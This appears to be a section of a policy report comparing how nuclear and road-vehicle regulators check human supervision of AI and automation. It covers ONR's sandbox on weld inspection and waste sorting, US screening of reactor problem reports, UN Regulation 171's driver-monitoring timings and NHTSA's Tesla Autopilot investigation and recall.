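The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves nuclear site licence holders to show how they will meet them. Licence holders do this in a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe. In a 2024 paper, ONR reported that the civil nuclear industry had not yet used AI for any critical safety or security function, although ONR was already regulating some early uses.

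In May 2026, ONR (2026) published the results of a regulatory sandbox, a project in which regulators and companies work through a proposed technology before wider deployment. It examined two uses of machine learning to analyse images or video and flag results for people. Participants included Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield and the company building Hinkley Point C. The Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation* had earlier suggested reading X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste as candidate uses.

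ONR had also commissioned research on how to characterise AI systems. Adelard, the safety consultancy that supported it, describes an approach based on a system's autonomy, the consequences of a failure, whether anyone can detect the failure, and whether they can recover from it. The table applies those factors to the two candidates.

| Factor | Reading weld images | Sorting radioactive waste |
|---|---|---|
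| Autonomy | The software marks possible flaws, and a qualified inspector accepts or rejects the weld. | The software proposes a category. It might also direct a machine that moves the waste. |
| Consequence | A flawed weld could leak or break. | Intermediate-level waste could enter a store built for low-level waste. |
| Detectability | A missed flaw may stay hidden until a later inspection or a leak. | Operators can measure the radiation from a package again before it leaves. |
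| Recoverability | Repair is fairly simple during construction and much harder once the pipe is radioactive. | Operators can move a package until it is buried or sealed in. |

On this reading, the weld software needs better human supervision than its low autonomy suggests. A person makes the final decision in both cases, but a wrong decision about a weld is harder to discover and may become harder to reverse. EASA's AI Level alone would not show this difference.

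ONR's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* recommends human factors methods to help operators develop appropriate trust in AI. Adelard lists over-reliance and skill fade among the concerns. The two can reinforce each other. An inspector who trusts the weld software may read fewer images alone and lose practice. Asking the inspector to be more careful won't restore the skill, so the inspector may then have more reason to defer to the software on a difficult weld.

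The detectability of a failure matters most to the supervisor, because software that passes a flawed weld gives no sign that it has failed. A safety case that relies on the operator to intervene therefore needs to identify what the operator will notice and when.

ONR has not settled how much evidence of this is enough, and its companion route map includes human factors among the areas for further research. In the meantime, inspectors can use the standard conditions attached to every UK nuclear site licence. These require that only suitably qualified and experienced people carry out duties that could affect safety, and that the licence holder keep adequate records of operation, inspection and maintenance. An inspector can compare the safety case with these records and with how people actually read the images. If the arrangement is unsafe, ONR can direct the licence holder to shut down a plant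 or process.

The nuclear industry has also long tested inspectors directly. In the United States, people who examine important reactor components with ultrasound qualify on test pieces containing flaws whose location they don't know. The test resembles the seeded-fault test for engine inspectors, but without AI it measures only unaided skill.

### Screening problem reports at US reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a strategic plan for AI for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. It distinguishes four levels of use, from software that offers insight to machines that operate without human intervention. At the second level, the software makes recommendations that could affect safety, and people vet them and carry them out. At the third, the machine acts under human oversight. In a 2024 joint paper, the NRC and the British and Canadian regulators advised developers to build on existing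 nuclear practice because the industry still lacked standards specific to AI.

Nuclear plants can use AI to sort problem reports. Staff at a plant write thousands of reports a year, about anything from a broken light to a valve that did not close. US quality rules have long required operators to identify and correct problems that affect safety, so someone has to decide which reports are serious. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a tool called MIRACLE that learns from past reports how to classify new ones.

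Unlike a driver or pilot, the supervisor here does not have to respond within seconds, and the text of the report remains available. The main danger is that, if the software is usually right, staff may gradually stop reading the reports it marks as minor. A report about a worn safety valve can then wait in the wrong queue for months.

Suppose a plant writes 8,000 reports a year, of which 160 are serious, and the software wrongly marks eight of the serious ones as minor. Staff who read only the reports marked serious will find none of the eight. An auditor would need to reread a random sample of about 2,450 of the roughly 7,850 reports marked minor to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the eight. At two minutes each, this would take about 82 hours, which is a lot of reading but quite manageable for a plant.

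NRC inspectors stationed at a plant have traditionally looked through new problem reports themselves. This gives them an independent view if they see the original reports, not just the software's list of serious ones. An inspector who finds a serious report among those classified as minor should ask who last read it and whether that person could have changed the classification.

### Road vehicles: watching the driver

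A driver who supervises a car's automation may have only a few seconds to correct it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control speed continuously but still need a driver, which engineers call Level 2 automation. The driver remains responsible for the vehicle and must watch the road throughout. An authority must approve each vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority examines the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety work and has the car tested on tracks and public roads.

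The car must check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. In the regulation's original version, a driver who looks away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h sets off a sequence of warnings. The table gives the latest time allowed for each step and how far a car at a steady 130 km/h would have travelled by then.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
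|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tell the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the warning more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

Manufacturers may set the warnings to come sooner. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road, and the manufacturer must have a way to deal with repeated short glances away. If the car has to begin an emergency stop more than once because the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the system must become unavailable for the rest of the journey.

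The regulation also requires that the driver be able to switch the system off at any time and override it by braking harder than it does. Turning the steering wheel against the system may take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. An inspector can measure that force, but it is much harder to measure whether a night-shift engineer has the power to hold back an engine.

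Driver monitoring comes closer to observing a review than any log of opened images, because the camera can detect whether the driver is looking at the road. But UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that these systems can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which the driver's eyes are on the road but they aren't paying attention.

The warning times are also disputed. Before the regulation was adopted, Mütze (2024) argued on behalf of the European Transport Safety Council, in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, that the system should have to act sooner when a driver is distracted.

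After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any crash it learns about that caused an injury needing medical care or set off the airbags, if the system was on or had been on in the previous five seconds. Once a year, it must also report how far cars drove with the system active and how often a driver's failure to respond triggered an emergency stop. It does not have to report how often drivers were alerted to look up or how often they corrected the system's mistakes. The authority could therefore see the most extreme lapses but miss a gradual decline in attention. The authority can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer no longer meets the relevant requirements.

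The UN body responsible for the regulation adopted another series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), strengthened driver monitoring but also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and cars start manoeuvres themselves, in more situations. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring these systems too close to full automation. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems, but did not provide the evidence China had asked for.

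The EU has extended monitoring to drivers who use no automation. All new cars sold there must now have a system that warns distracted drivers (Shu, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, July 2026).

### The Autopilot investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards and require a recall. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which closed in April 2024, NHTSA judged human supervision mainly by what happened when that supervision failed.

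Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. The driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. As NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains, it set aside 489 of these, because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

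- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.
- In 145, the car left the road where there was little grip, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111, the driver appeared to have switched off automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on.

Investigators used video and vehicle data from the frontal crashes to work out how long before each crash an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives results for the 109 crashes with enough data.

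| How long the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these incidents, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Investigators could establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 percent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time.

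These drivers had passed Tesla's own engagement checks, so the car's records could show that a driver was engaged shortly before failing to react to a visible truck.

The evidence is strong for the individual crashes, but the percentages don't measure how well Autopilot drivers supervise in general, because nobody had counted the hazards that drivers handled successfully. Suppose drivers faced 10,000 hazards that Autopilot could not handle, and dealt with 9,900 of them. The crash file would contain only the other 100, and would probably show late braking in most of those. NHTSA also lacked a reliable crash rate, because the data Tesla receives automatically comes mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. In 2021, airbags deployed in 18 percent of the crashes that US police reported.

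As well as counting crashes, NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. It found Autopilot to be an outlier because it checked drivers weakly and let them use it very freely. In the other cars NHTSA tested, drivers could adjust the steering and the assistance would then resume by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched off its own steering when overridden, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to expect too much of the system. The comparison supports the conclusion that Autopilot's design, and not only careless driving, contributed to the crashes.

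Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected vehicles in December 2023. It accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse in some circumstances. It issued a software update intended to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on.

### Whether the recall worked

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated vehicles and concerns from the agency's own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

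Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8 percent of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). On EASA's scale for management systems, this figure shows that the remedy is in use, but not that it is effective. To judge its effectiveness, NHTSA would need to know whether drivers of updated cars respond sooner to hazards.

Later investigations have focused on Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also needs a driver's constant attention. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.9 million vehicles after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated a separate inquiry, covering 3.2 million vehicles, into whether FSD detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver. NHTSA (2026) planned to examine those warnings, an updated detection system and six recent incidents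 that might be related. If FSD doesn't detect poor visibility, a driver waiting for an alert may take over too late.

In September 2026, a member of Congress wrote to the US transportation secretary to ask what NHTSA was doing about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). The letter cited an NBC News report that had identified 43 videos of such drivers, 17 of them from 2026. Tesla says that Autopilot and FSD require fully attentive drivers. Online videos can't show how common sleeping is, but even a few are a reason to test, as the letter proposed, whether the monitoring can detect a driver in sunglasses or a hat.

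Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, that federal records listed three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD reported as engaged. A report of engagement does not establish that the system caused the crash or that the driver was inattentive, and redactions make it harder for outsiders to find out.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. NTSB (2026), the US accident investigation board, examined two fatal 2024 crashes in which Fords using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both, and called for standard performance requirements. The board, which can only make recommendations, also asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify the manufacturer of crashes that it must report (NTSB letter). NHTSA would then depend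 less on whether manufacturers happen to learn of crashes.

The Autopilot figures also support Mütze's argument that the five seconds European rules allow before a first warning can be too long. In 50 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. A driver who looked away just as such a hazard appeared could hit it before the first warning if the car waited the full five seconds. The data don't show how many crashes a shorter limit would prevent, because many of the drivers may have looked away earlier, and a warning could then have come in time even under the current limit.

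### Comparing the four sectors

| Sector | Records of supervision | Direct tests of the person | Power to restrict use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Workshops keep maintenance records. EASA's recording objectives would capture more of the interaction with AI, but they are guidance for developers. | Pilots take simulator checks and airport screeners see planted threats. Engineers who review AI results have no comparable routine test. | Authorities must limit or prohibit the activity after a level 1 finding, and can suspend a certificate. |
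| Medicines | Audit trails show changed and deleted data. Draft Annex 22 adds records of human checks where the company tested the model less. | People who inspect sterile products by eye requalify every year on known defects. The draft would also monitor operators who check AI. | Authorities can suspend a manufacturing authorisation, and companies can hold or recall a batch. |
| Nuclear | The safety case explains the person's role, and operating and inspection records show what was done. | Control-room staff take simulator tests. In the US, ultrasonic inspectors qualify on hidden flaws. | ONR can direct a plant or process to shut down. |
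| Road vehicles | Under Regulation 171, manufacturers report serious crashes and emergency stops. US investigators depend heavily on what the manufacturer collects. | The car monitors hands and eyes during the journey, but doesn't test whether the driver would notice an error. | European authorities can withdraw approval. NHTSA can require a recall. |

Some of these differences follow from the work being regulated. A car has to monitor its driver continuously because reviewing a log later can't prevent a collision, while a vial, a weld or an engine can usually wait for a second inspection. Road regulators also have to put most of the burden on the manufacturer, since a private driver has no shift supervisor or training file. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to give drivers clear information about the system, but UNECE accepts that nobody can guarantee drivers will read it.

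The number of failures also limits what a regulator can learn from them. NHTSA could look for patterns in 467 crashes, but a nuclear regulator can't wait for even a few serious accidents. It has to judge supervision by analysis, simulators and test pieces, much as a single engine shop must.

Other differences come more from regulatory habit than from the work being supervised. The same car needs approval before sale in Europe, but only the manufacturer's own certification in the United States. A person who looks for glass in vials takes an annual test on known defects, while an engineer who looks for cracks in turbine blades does not have to. Realistic blade defects are harder to collect for a test, but shops can pool them.

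Drug makers have long experience of looking for altered data but less experience of recording whether somebody examined an output before accepting it. To record this, they could copy the practice of an engine shop that logs each image its engineers open.

Aviation authorities could also borrow NHTSA's question about how long a hazard was visible. Whenever a later inspection finds a crack that both the software and the engineer missed, the authority could ask someone who doesn't know the history to examine the original photograph. If that person finds the crack easily, the authority should look at how the shop reviews images. If nobody can see it, more careful review won't help, and the shop needs a better photograph or another inspection method.
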